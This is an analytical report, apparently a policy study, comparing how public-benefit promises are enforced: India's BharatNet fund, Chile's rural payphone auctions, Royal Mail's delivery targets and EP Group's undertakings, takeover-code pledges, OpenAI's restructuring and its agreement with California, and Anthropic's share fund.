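The government told the committee that BharatNet had made 214,904 village councils "service ready" by November 2025, about 81% of the total. In August 2026 the same committee's *Review of the Performance of Schemes/Projects under Digital Bharat Nidhi* reported that only 78,899 councils, about 30%, had an operational connection in February. "Service ready" meant that contractors had installed a connection at some point, so it hid the same gap as Telkom's count of installed lines.

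The gap is smaller for homes. BharatNet had provided 1.39 million home and institutional fibre connections by November, but 948,000 were active in February. The telecom department's top official had already told the committee that the programme's first two phases "did not achieve the level of success that they were intended to".

The mobile projects did better. By February 2026, companies had switched on 24,198 of the 34,780 towers planned under current schemes. Private operators had finished 89% of their towers and state-owned BSNL 64%, although BSNL signed most of its agreements later. Private contractors also needed oversight. CAG's *Report No. 5 of 2026* (2026) found that the fund had failed to recover ₹85 million in penalties from Bharti Airtel for a late project.

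### When an unspent balance is defensible

A fund that builds networks over ten years should hold some money in reserve. India's fund had promised ₹1,692 billion to projects by late 2025, far more than its balance, so officials can fairly say the unspent money has a purpose. Spending it faster, before contractors were ready, could have produced more connections that did not work. Without some subsidy, companies would have little reason to build in the 9,477 Indian villages that still had no mobile coverage in November 2025.

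This defence depends on the money eventually being spent. The current phase of BharatNet will cost ₹1,396 billion over ten years, and about ₹1,327 billion of that remained to be paid in November 2025. Spending on BharatNet was ₹40 billion in the year to March 2025, and at that rate the remainder would take 33 years to pay. The Centre for Policy Research, an Indian think tank, calculated that the fund's balance had grown more than 2.3 times in the decade to March 2024, which is hard to attribute to a temporary delay.

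A 2013 survey for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, found that more than a third of 64 universal service funds had not yet paid out any money. The GSMA's members pay the levies for these funds and want them lowered, but official figures from Brazil and India support its complaint that the money goes unspent. A law taxing AI developers to pay for public access would also need a deadline for spending the money.

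### Chile's auctions for rural payphones

Chile did much better with a small fund that it set up in 1994. The government identified rural places without a telephone, grouped them into projects and set a maximum subsidy for each project. Companies bid for the right to install and run payphones there, and whichever asked for the smallest subsidy won.

By about 2000 the programme had brought payphones to roughly 6,000 places with 2.2 million inhabitants. The first auctions used only about half the money available, because companies asked for no subsidy on many projects. They expected to earn enough from calls, or wanted the licence and radio frequencies that came with the project so they could sell other services nearby.

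South Africa's officials had to forecast how many lines people could afford and what a monopoly was worth to Telkom, and both estimates could be badly wrong. Chile's auction instead made companies, which knew their own costs, reveal how little support they would accept. Chile's service was also easier to sustain, since a village could share one payphone and nobody had to keep up a monthly payment. Chile paid the subsidy only after checking that the telephones worked.

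The method needs several serious bidders, and Chile had them because it had already opened its telephone market to competition. It also suits services that officials can describe exactly. Payphones were much simpler to promise than the broadband networks in the American auction of 2020, and an inspector could test one by making a call.

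## Royal Mail's delivery duty and the undertakings of its buyer

Britain tests its postal service directly, as Chile did its payphones. A panel of households and businesses posts letters and records when they arrive. Recent results show that Royal Mail, the former state postal company, delivers about a quarter of first-class letters late. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has fined Royal Mail three times since 2023 and has also loosened the company's delivery duties. EP Group, a Czech company, bought Royal Mail's parent in 2025 after making its own promises to the government.

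### What Royal Mail owes

The Postal Services Act 2011 requires at least one collection and one delivery of letters every day from Monday to Saturday, across the country. The price must be affordable and the same everywhere. Only Parliament can lower these minimums. Ofcom sets most of the other requirements, including how quickly letters must arrive. Until April 2026, Royal Mail had to deliver 93% of first-class post by the next working day and 98.5% of second-class post within three working days, averaged over the year excluding the Christmas period.

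Ofcom's *Decision finding Royal Mail contravened its Quality of Service performance targets* (2024) describes the survey used to measure Royal Mail's performance. Royal Mail designs the survey to a European standard, but a research company runs it, using test letters that Royal Mail cannot identify. An auditor who reports to Ofcom reviews the results. In the year to March 2024, the first-class figure had a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points. This is better evidence than New Jersey's board ever had about Verizon.

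### Three fines and another investigation

Royal Mail reported missing its first-class target in eight of the 11 years to March 2023. Ofcom fined it for only two of them, including £1.5 million for 2018/19. Ofcom excused the pandemic years and let some narrow misses pass. Later fines were larger, but the service barely improved.

| Year to March | First class on time (target 93%) | Second class on time (target 98.5%) | Fine |
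|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 73.7% | 90.7% | £5.6 million |
| 2024 | 74.5% | 92.4% | £10.5 million |
| 2025 | 76.5% | 92.2% | £21 million |
| 2026 | 75.7% | 90.2% | None by late November 2026 |

Royal Mail reported these figures, but Ofcom can raise them to allow for events outside the company's control. For the year to March 2023, which included 18 days of strikes, Ofcom raised them to 82% and 95.5%, according to ChannelX's *Royal Mail £5.6m fine for not delivering on time* (2023), but Royal Mail still missed both targets.

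The next year Royal Mail attributed its breach to its finances and to a delayed union vote on a pay deal. Ofcom (2024) accepted neither as a justification, because a company has to manage its finances around its obligations. In the third case, Ofcom (2025) noted that Royal Mail had planned to reach 85% for first class and 97% for second class by March 2025 but fell far short of both. Ofcom reduced each fine by 30% because Royal Mail admitted the breach and settled.

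In June 2026 Ofcom (2026) opened a fourth investigation, which will also examine whether Royal Mail put parcels ahead of letters. Whistleblowers and unions have alleged this, and the company denies it.

### Whether late delivery paid

To estimate what Royal Mail gained in 2023/24, Ofcom multiplied the company's shortfall against the first-class target, in letters, by the price difference between first and second class. It treated the result as an upper limit, since many customers would have paid for first class anyway. Ofcom redacted the figure in its published decision, but disclosed that it had considered a penalty of £30 million to £40 million in light of the gain, the harm to customers and the need for deterrence. It then chose £15 million, which the discount reduced to £10.5 million.

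Ofcom's estimate covers only extra revenue. Royal Mail may also have saved money by employing too few people to finish its rounds, and its accounts do not show how much on-time delivery would have cost. According to those accounts, it lost £348 million in 2023/24 and made £12 million in 2024/25, so the £21 million fine was larger than its 2024/25 profit. Royal Mail argued that any gain was insignificant compared with the cost of the universal service.

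The fines look small beside the number of late letters and the price of a stamp. MPs questioning Ofcom in March 2026 put the number of late letters at about 220 million a year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents. Spread over that many letters, £21 million is less than 10p each. The BBC's *Royal Mail to scrap second-class post on Saturdays* reported that a first-class stamp had risen from 85p in 2022 to £1.70 by the time of the 2025 reform. The fines also went to the Treasury, so people who had missed a hospital appointment because of a late letter got nothing from them.

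By law, Ofcom can fine Royal Mail up to 10% of the turnover of its postal business. Letters alone brought in about £3.7 billion a year, so the maximum fine was above £370 million. Ofcom fined Royal Mail far less than that because the regulator must also keep the universal service financially sustainable. A company that was losing money could therefore expect a smaller fine. New York's regulator had a similar problem with Charter, since the strongest penalty would have hurt the customers it was trying to protect. Ordering Royal Mail to spend the same money on delivery staff would probably have helped its customers more than a payment to the Treasury.

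### The 2025 reform

In July 2025 Ofcom let Royal Mail deliver second-class letters on alternate weekdays. An address might get them on Monday, Wednesday and Friday one week and on Tuesday and Thursday the next, for a total of five delivery days a fortnight instead of 12. First-class letters were still to be delivered six days a week. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, complained that this arrangement let Ofcom avoid asking Parliament to amend the 2011 Act.

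Ofcom's *Review of the universal postal service and other postal regulation* (2025) also lowered the first-class target to 90% and the second-class target to 95%. In exchange, it added a limit on very late post, requiring Royal Mail to deliver 99% of first-class letters within three working days and 99% of second-class letters within five.

The main argument for the reform is that people send fewer letters. Ofcom's *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025) reports that Royal Mail delivered 14.3 billion letters in 2011/12 and 6.6 billion in 2023/24. A postal worker with half as many letters still walks much the same round, so each letter costs more to deliver. Ofcom estimated that the change to second class could save £250 million to £425 million a year. Its research found that people cared more about price and reliability than speed, and it had earlier reported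 that only 4% of users expected the change to affect them very significantly. The new second-class target matched Germany's and was higher than those in Spain, Norway and Poland.

Critics doubted that customers would see the benefit. Citizens Advice (2026), a consumer charity, calculated that the price of a first-class stamp had risen by 137% over six years in which Royal Mail met none of its annual delivery targets. In May 2025, while Ofcom was still deciding whether to allow alternate-day delivery, Royal Mail wrote to its business customers about the change. The letter said that the change depended on Ofcom's approval, but Ofcom (2025) wrote to the company about the letter.

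The lower targets are harder to defend than the new delivery pattern. Ofcom's *Investigation into Royal Mail’s quality of service performance in 2024/25* (2025) says the company would have missed the lower targets by a considerable margin too. Royal Mail was delivering 77% of first-class mail on time, so cutting the target from 93% to 90% made little practical difference.

### How the service has performed since

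The new rules took effect in July 2025, but Royal Mail began its new delivery model only in June 2026, after reaching a deal with its union, according to Post & Parcel's *Ofcom* (2026). Its results for the year to March 2026 show that performance worsened during the wait, but they are little help in judging whether the reform works.

From April to June 2026, Royal Mail delivered 85% of first-class post and 91.4% of second-class post on time. *Royal Mail set to miss first-class delivery target for fourth year* (Ingham, 2026) reports that these figures fell to 82.5% and 87.2% in the following quarter. The first-class figure was still 9.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier and ahead of the company's improvement plan. Royal Mail does not expect to meet its targets until April 2027. It had expected to have the new delivery model in place everywhere by Christmas, but *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter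 Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it has postponed part of the overhaul until after the holiday.

A committee of MPs concluded in a May 2026 report that the regulator, Ofcom, was failing, according to Beyond the Vote's *The regulation of postal services* (2026). Ofcom made no unannounced inspections of delivery offices, while Royal Mail made about 100 a week. Ofcom would not tell Parliament how many letters arrived late, because the law protected that figure as commercially confidential. In its *Statement on the Business and Trade Committee’s report* (2026), Ofcom defended its reform and said the real issue was whether Royal Mail would carry out its improvement plan.

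### When a duty should shrink

Ofcom had good evidence that people needed fewer letter deliveries, and keeping the 2011 duty unchanged would have become steadily more expensive for the people still buying stamps. A regulator should be able to reduce a duty when demand falls this far. The danger is that a company neglects its duty and then asks for a lighter one because it cannot meet the old one.

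Ofcom could have guarded against this by tying the lower targets to results, for example by keeping the old targets until Royal Mail delivered 85% of first-class post on time for a full year. Royal Mail could object that it needed savings before it could improve. That is a fair argument for alternate-day delivery, which cuts costs directly, but a weaker one for lowering targets that the company was missing by 16 points.

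The cost of delivering each letter rises when fewer people send them, but OpenAI's total computing costs fall when fewer people use free ChatGPT accounts. An AI developer that wanted to cut back a binding free service would therefore need a reason other than falling demand, such as a safety problem or a sharp rise in the cost of running its models, and the regulator would need access to its financial accounts to check.

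### What EP Group promised

EP Group, which the Czech billionaire Daniel Křetínský controls, agreed in May 2024 to buy Royal Mail's parent company, International Distribution Services (IDS), for about £3.6 billion. That December, EP Group and the business secretary signed the *Deed of Undertaking* (2024), which sets different time limits for different promises.

| Promise | Duration |
|---|---|
| Remain the universal service provider, with one national price and six-day first-class delivery | Until EP Group and Křetínský give up control |
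| Limit payments to shareholders, keep the headquarters and tax residence in Britain, recognise the unions | Five years |
| Keep control of Royal Mail and its sister parcel company, GLS | Three years |
| Pay for Royal Mail's modernisation, with an exception for some unusual shocks | At least three years |

EP Group first offered to maintain the universal service for only five years, and the government negotiated the longer term, according to Royal Mail's *IDS acquisition update* (2024). But the promise mostly repeats what Ofcom already requires, and its terms change when Ofcom's rules do. It specifies six-day delivery only for first-class letters, so the later cut to second-class deliveries did not breach it.

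The limit on payments to shareholders adds more. For five years, EP Group can generally take money out of Royal Mail only if three conditions hold:

- Royal Mail's net debt is no more than twice its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and its board expects this to continue for a year.
- The payment would not seriously harm the universal service.
- Delivery scores for the latest year are at least as good as in 2023/24.

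There are exceptions, including payments on some older debts and up to £15 million a year for the parent company's running costs.

The delivery condition is easy to meet. Ofcom fined Royal Mail for its 2023/24 scores of 74.5% for first-class mail and 92.4% for second-class the same month EP Group signed the deed. Even so, Royal Mail's second-class score for the year to March 2026 was 90.2%, which is too low to allow an ordinary dividend. Once Royal Mail has substantial profits to distribute, this condition could cost its owner far more than Ofcom's fines have.

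The government also received a special share in Royal Mail, worth £1, with no dividend and no vote at shareholder meetings. It lets the government block the company from moving its headquarters or tax residence abroad, but gives it no say over deliveries, prices or jobs. The share has no expiry date and would remain in force if the company were sold. However, the veto lapses if Royal Mail's board reasonably decides, after independent advice, that new British taxes treat the company unfairly compared with its competitors and seriously harm it financially.

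A buyer that takes control within the first five years must accept the deed for the rest of that period. After that, EP Group only has to encourage a buyer to discuss similar commitments with the government. Royal Mail's duties under the 2011 Act would remain.

Only the business secretary can enforce the deed, which expressly gives no rights to anyone else, including unions and customers. The business secretary can ask a court to order EP Group to comply, and EP Group has given up the right to argue that it should pay compensation instead. The government can also demand an independent monitor from a major accountancy firm, at EP Group's expense. The deed sets no fixed penalties.

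The deed also requires EP Group to negotiate in good faith with the unions. When talks stalled, an MP asked whether the government would make the new owner honour its agreements. The responsible minister replied in a written answer, *Royal Mail* (McDougall, 2026), that the business secretary had met both sides twice and that the deed provided for an independent review of compliance. The MPs' committee credited the business secretary's personal intervention with ending the deadlock.

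### Kraft, Arm and the Takeover Code

EP Group's deed states that its promises are not "post-offer undertakings" under the City Code on Takeovers and Mergers, the rulebook for bids for British public companies, so the Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, cannot enforce them. That category exists largely because Kraft, after buying Cadbury in 2010, closed a chocolate factory it had said it believed it could keep open.

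While bidding for Cadbury in 2009, the American food company Kraft said it believed it could keep open the Somerdale factory near Bristol, which Cadbury had planned to close. Kraft won control in February 2010 and confirmed the closure a week later. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft. It found that Kraft had honestly believed what it said but had lacked reasonable grounds, because Kraft did not know how far Cadbury had gone in moving production to Poland.

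The Panel tightened the Code in 2011. In 2015, after Pfizer's failed bid for AstraZeneca raised similar doubts, it separated binding undertakings from statements of intention. A bidder that gives a post-offer undertaking must label it as one, say how long it lasts and word it precisely enough for an outsider to check. The Panel can require progress reports and an independent supervisor, and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking. A statement of intention only has to be honest and reasonable when the bidder makes it. If the bidder changes its plans within 12 months, it must publicly explain why.

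Kraft could still have closed Somerdale under these rules if it had stated only an intention, but workers and shareholders would have known it was not bound. A similar rule would make AI companies say which benefit pledges are binding. OpenAI's offer of "frontier models" to scientists would be too vague to count as an undertaking.

The Japanese investment company SoftBank gave post-offer undertakings in 2016, when it bought the chip designer Arm for about £24 billion. It promised to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years and, by the end of that period, to at least double Arm's British workforce and increase its staff abroad. SoftBank had to report its progress to the Panel, and a headcount is hard to dispute. Arm's British workforce had roughly doubled by the deadline in September 2021. The undertakings did not require SoftBank to keep the new jobs after that date, and six months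 later Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, mostly in Britain and the United States.

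## OpenAI's charitable mission and its agreement with California

Unlike SoftBank's promises about Arm's workforce, which expired after five years, OpenAI's oldest benefit pledge has no expiry date, because OpenAI began as a charity and a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI became a Delaware nonprofit corporation in 2015, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

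Charity law makes OpenAI's mission more binding than a press release. But the phrase "benefits all of humanity" doesn't specify a sum, service or date, so OpenAI's directors have had a lot of freedom to decide what the mission requires.

### The Charter and the profit cap

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter with four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperation. Its most specific promise, which concerns safety, is that if a careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter makes no equally specific promise about sharing benefits.

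OpenAI made a much more precise promise in 2019, when it set up a for-profit company under the charity's control to raise money from investors. It capped their returns and gave the charity a right to everything above the caps. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicting that if the company created far more value than any existing one, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

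The cap was attractive as a benefit pledge because it cost investors nothing unless OpenAI became extremely successful, in which case it would have given the public most of the money. But it gave the public nothing until then. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the for-profit company took over most of the work. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away $7.6 million.

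### What replaced the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to separate the charity from the business. The charity would have funded health care, education and science, with no more control over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would keep the charity in control, but it still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits.

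OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. In place of its right to profits above the caps, the foundation received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

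Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Let V be the total that the company eventually pays its owners, and C the most that investors could have received under their caps. Leaving aside the warrant and the charity's small direct stake in the old company, the two arrangements give the charity:

- old terms: nothing until V reaches C, then V − C
- new terms: 0.26 × V

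The conversion gave the charity more if OpenAI has ordinary success, but much less in the extreme success that the cap existed for. The old terms are worth more to the charity when OpenAI's total payout (V) is greater than about 1.35 times the combined caps (C). If the caps added up to $5 trillion, for example, a $2 trillion payout would give the charity nothing under the old terms and $520 billion under the new ones. A $20 trillion payout would give it $15 trillion under the old terms and $5.2 trillion under the new ones.

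OpenAI has never disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate C. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several policy advocates. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the exchange a loss for the public unless the stake and the warrant together matched the expected value of what the charity gave up, and considered such a match unlikely.

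Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make OpenAI less likely to earn enough to reach the caps, but that also means keeping them would have cost investors little. Obsolete argued that investors would only bother fighting the caps if they saw a real chance of reaching them. That chance could be small, because even a low probability of trillions of dollars is worth a lot.

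OpenAI gained from the deal. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, and the deal cleared the way for a stock market listing. In return, the two attorneys general could ask for conditions, as New York's regulator had done with Charter.

### The memorandum with California

The attorneys general had this power because they supervise charities. If either had thought OpenAI was misusing charitable assets, they could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) instead signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October and agreed not to object. Several of the memorandum's 28 clauses concern benefit-sharing.

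Clause 4 requires the company to publish the Charter, which was already on its website. The clause describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission", so the attorney general could complain if OpenAI openly abandoned them. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain noted that the Charter is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have bound the company more firmly.

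Clause 13 is more useful. It requires the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, AI models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent.

If the foundation wanted to supply an AI medical assistant to clinics in Kenya, clause 13 would seem to let it demand the company's models and some engineers to adapt them. The clause is the nearest thing in the memorandum to a binding access pledge, and unlike OpenAI's offers to teachers and scientists, it has no end date. But it gives the clinics no rights, and the foundation is not obliged to ask on their behalf. If it did ask, most of the company's directors would also be directors of the foundation.

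Under clause 17, the company must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to do this. But the clause does not list any figures the report must contain or require an independent check. OpenAI could report how many free users it has but leave out how many live in poor countries or how often they run into usage limits.

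Clause 19 makes the foundation give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of four things:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the foundation's special voting rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The memorandum does not let the attorney general veto these changes, but 21 days is enough time to ask a court to stop one. Clause 20 also lets the office hire experts at the foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. But the list has a large gap, because the foundation can sell shares, cut its grants or drop a funding commitment without giving notice under this clause.

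Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under clause 24, and both sides accept its jurisdiction. Under clause 27, the memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it. This is a big improvement on Comcast's duty to poor families, which lasted three school years. But a future attorney general could release OpenAI by signing a letter, without a public hearing or the consent of anyone the mission is meant to benefit.

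Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, imposed similar conditions after a review of more than a year. The company must use the Charter's principles, and the foundation must have access to the company's technology and staff. Jennings also hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the deal. California relied partly on OpenAI's own representation that the exchange was financially fair to the charity when it decided not to object.

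### What the memorandum leaves out

The memorandum sets no payout floor, a minimum amount a fund or foundation must spend each year. The foundation could hold its shares for decades, give away very little and still comply with every clause. Its directors would owe a duty to the mission under Delaware law, but they could argue that waiting would let them give more later.

American tax law requires private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year. The rule does not apply to public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit has historically filed its taxes as one. The memorandum could have set the same minimum, which would have required the foundation to distribute $6.5 billion a year on a stake of $130 billion.

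The memorandum also sets no deadline for spending. The day after signing it, OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, meaning work to prepare society for AI's risks, but gave no dates. Under Clause 25, the memorandum contains all the terms the parties agreed, so the $25 billion is a separate promise that OpenAI made on its own. California could have made it binding by adding the sum and a date to the memorandum.

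The public also has no right to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI could close the free version of ChatGPT without breaching the agreement, and its proposal for a public wealth fund creates no such right either.

The duty to put the mission first applies only to questions of safety and security, on which Clause 8 forbids the company's directors to consider shareholders' financial interests. On other questions, such as what to charge a school in Ghana, they can weigh the mission against profit like the directors of any other public benefit corporation.

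The enforcement terms also have two weaknesses. The memorandum sets no penalties, so a judge would have to decide how to penalize OpenAI for, say, a missing annual report. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many clauses describe what the company will do. If the company failed to do it, California might have to sue the foundation for not using its control over the company.

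### What the foundation has spent

The largest sums the foundation has announced are much bigger than what it has paid so far. In March 2026 Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year. This included early spending towards the $25 billion commitment, as well as jobs and community programmes outside it. In August the foundation said it was well on the way to the goal, with a team that was still small and more than 20 jobs to fill.

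The community grants are easier to trace. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* gives the amounts for the first two rounds, and the foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the groups in the third. Recipients can spend the money as they choose and do not have to use OpenAI's products, which addresses an early fear that the grants would mostly buy customers for ChatGPT.

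| Date | What the foundation announced or paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, with no deadline | $25 billion |
| December 2025 | Grants to 208 American community groups | $40.5 million |
| March 2026 | Expected investment over the next year | At least $1 billion |
| Spring 2026 | More grants from the same community fund | $9.5 million |
| October 2026 | Grants to 163 American nonprofits | $50 million |
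| Early December 2026 | Commitments approved in the previous eight months | $1 billion, with several hundred million dollars paid |

The last row comes from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. On these figures, the foundation approved its first $1 billion about four months ahead of schedule, a respectable start for an organisation that gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

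The $1 billion is still small compared with the foundation's wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion for the share rights. The $1 billion is 0.6% of that, and the $25 billion commitment is 15%. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need at least 25 years to meet that commitment.

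The foundation has good reasons not to spend faster at first. Almost all of its wealth is in one company's shares, which could fall sharply in value and which it has to sell or borrow against before it can make large grants. A small team would probably waste money if it had to give away $8 billion in its first year. India's broadband programme is an example of a fund with more money than its projects could absorb. A payout floor that started at 1% and rose to 5% over several years would have allowed for these problems.

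Most of the community money has also stayed in the United States, and the foundation's most visible grants so far have gone to American nonprofits. Its mission is to benefit all of humanity, but neither attorney general required it to fund work abroad. Its early work on Alzheimer's disease and public health data may eventually help people everywhere.

### The share that controls the board

The foundation can sell its whole 26% stake without losing its right to choose the company's directors. Its ordinary shares carry its financial interest, while separate shares, called Class N common stock, carry control over the board (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). Bracy and co-author Orson Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that has campaigned over the restructuring.

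The foundation can sell shares to fund medical research and still appoint OpenAI's board, because that power comes from its Class N stock. If the power depended on its 26% stake, every share it sold to pay for a grant would weaken its control over OpenAI, and the directors would have an excuse never to sell. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its business or issue more Class N stock.

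Selling its shares would still weaken the foundation somewhat. Only the foundation can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If the foundation opposes a removal with its 26% of the votes, about 90% of the remaining votes must favour it (66.7 ÷ 74). If the foundation sold all its shares, two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would be enough. The foundation could appoint replacements, but shareholders could keep removing directors they thought cared too much about the mission.

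Under clause 2 of the memorandum, the foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N stock. The company's duty to seek the foundation's approval lasts only while the foundation holds that stock. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since giving up the stock would be a change of control.

The warrant rewards the foundation only if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, so a board unsure about releasing a risky model would have a financial reason to go ahead. Not For Private Gain raised this as a safety concern. The same incentive applies to access, because a cheap service for poor users might slow the profit growth that makes the warrant pay out.

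### The critics' report card

A year after the deal, campaigners who had written to California's attorney general about OpenAI's board published *OpenAI Report Card*. The report is advocacy, though many of its facts are still useful. Its grades follow from the view, stated in the introduction, that "it was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit.

The campaigners concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them. The memorandum gave the foundation a year to have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, several weeks before the deadline. Nine of its 11 directors still sat on both boards, including two finance executives who had joined in July.

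The overlap matters because many of the foundation's rights are against the company. When the foundation asks for free models under clause 13, the same nine people have to represent both the charity and the business that bears the cost. They must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it. The campaigners also objected to OpenAI's business ties with companies in which its directors hold stakes.

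The campaigners criticised OpenAI for closing safety teams and removing the word "safety" from a mission statement. The memorandum gives the foundation's safety committee the power to halt a model's release and sets out who may chair it, but it contains no requirement about staff or money. The campaigners therefore overstated its terms when they wrote that it requires the foundation to staff and fund the committee properly. A year earlier, Not For Private Gain had more fairly recommended such resources as something to watch for.

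OpenAI presents the same structure much more favourably. When the restructuring closed, Bret Taylor said that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now had a direct path to major resources. The foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently of the company. Taylor is right about the legal powers, and the foundation certainly has more usable money than the old nonprofit did. The claim of independence is harder to accept while nine of 11 directors serve both organisations. Requiring most of the foundation's directors to sit only on its own board would have dealt with this, but the attorneys general asked for two such directors.

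Some of OpenAI's opponents credited the attorneys general with improving the restructuring plan. Not For Private Gain still considered the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission, but called the result substantially better than the 2024 proposal, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all oversight of the business.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it money in its early years. He later sued the company and Altman for $150 billion, accusing them of abandoning its charitable purpose for commercial gain. His central claim, breach of charitable trust, was that OpenAI had accepted donations for one purpose and used them for another.

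Musk's case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. OpenAI argued that it could not have paid for advanced AI as an ordinary nonprofit and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was at OpenAI. In May 2026, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

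OpenAI won the verdict because the jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and a court could reach that question only if an appeal overturned the finding about the deadline.

The deadline for suing is a particular problem for anyone enforcing a long-term promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, and at each stage it could say that the mission was unchanged. A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, but waiting until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline.

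Musk had an argument for standing because he had been a donor, but an ordinary ChatGPT user would have had almost no argument for it. Obsolete noted that the judge had indicated she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, and that the attorneys general already had the power to challenge it but chose not to.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general does not have to show that she donated to OpenAI or lost money because of it. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, which would make a time-limit defence like the one that defeated Musk much harder to use.

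The memorandum improves on these general powers by giving California regular information: senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's board twice a year. Bracy and Aguilar reported in July 2026 that the office had confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, and California sued the company that November over its safeguards. The office is therefore willing to confront OpenAI, but it is far easier to argue in court that the company missed a safety duty than that it interpreted "benefits all of humanity" too narrowly.

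The attorney general's office also has an interest in keeping OpenAI in California. The memorandum's opening paragraphs praise OpenAI for the jobs and tax revenue it brings to the state, and its first clause keeps the headquarters there. Obsolete reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed, although Altman said publicly that he had told the attorney general they would not threaten to leave. Both attorneys general are elected by voters in their own states, who have an obvious interest in local jobs. The clinics in Kenya are also among OpenAI's beneficiaries, but their patients cannot vote for either official and have no standing to sue if neither acts.

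## Anthropic's pledge of shares to a public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board could choose to add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic set up the fund as part of the company, so charity regulators do not oversee it. Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation because it is a charity.

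Anthropic did not disclose the baseline at first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that the company had also not specified the fund's overseers, recipients or payment schedule.

### What the final prospectus settled

On 19 November, the day trading began, Anthropic filed its final prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors when it offers them shares. Anthropic had by then put 846,840,960 shares into the fund, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report on the filing. That was 5% of its shares on 30 June, including those it might issue for stock options and convertible debt. At the offer price of $83, they were worth $70.3 billion.

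The transfer implies that stockholders approved the plan, but 日本時事新聞 does not mention a vote. Any approval probably came quickly, because the shares were in the fund eight days after the announcement, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic was still private then, and a private Delaware company can usually collect signed consents from its stockholders instead of holding a meeting.

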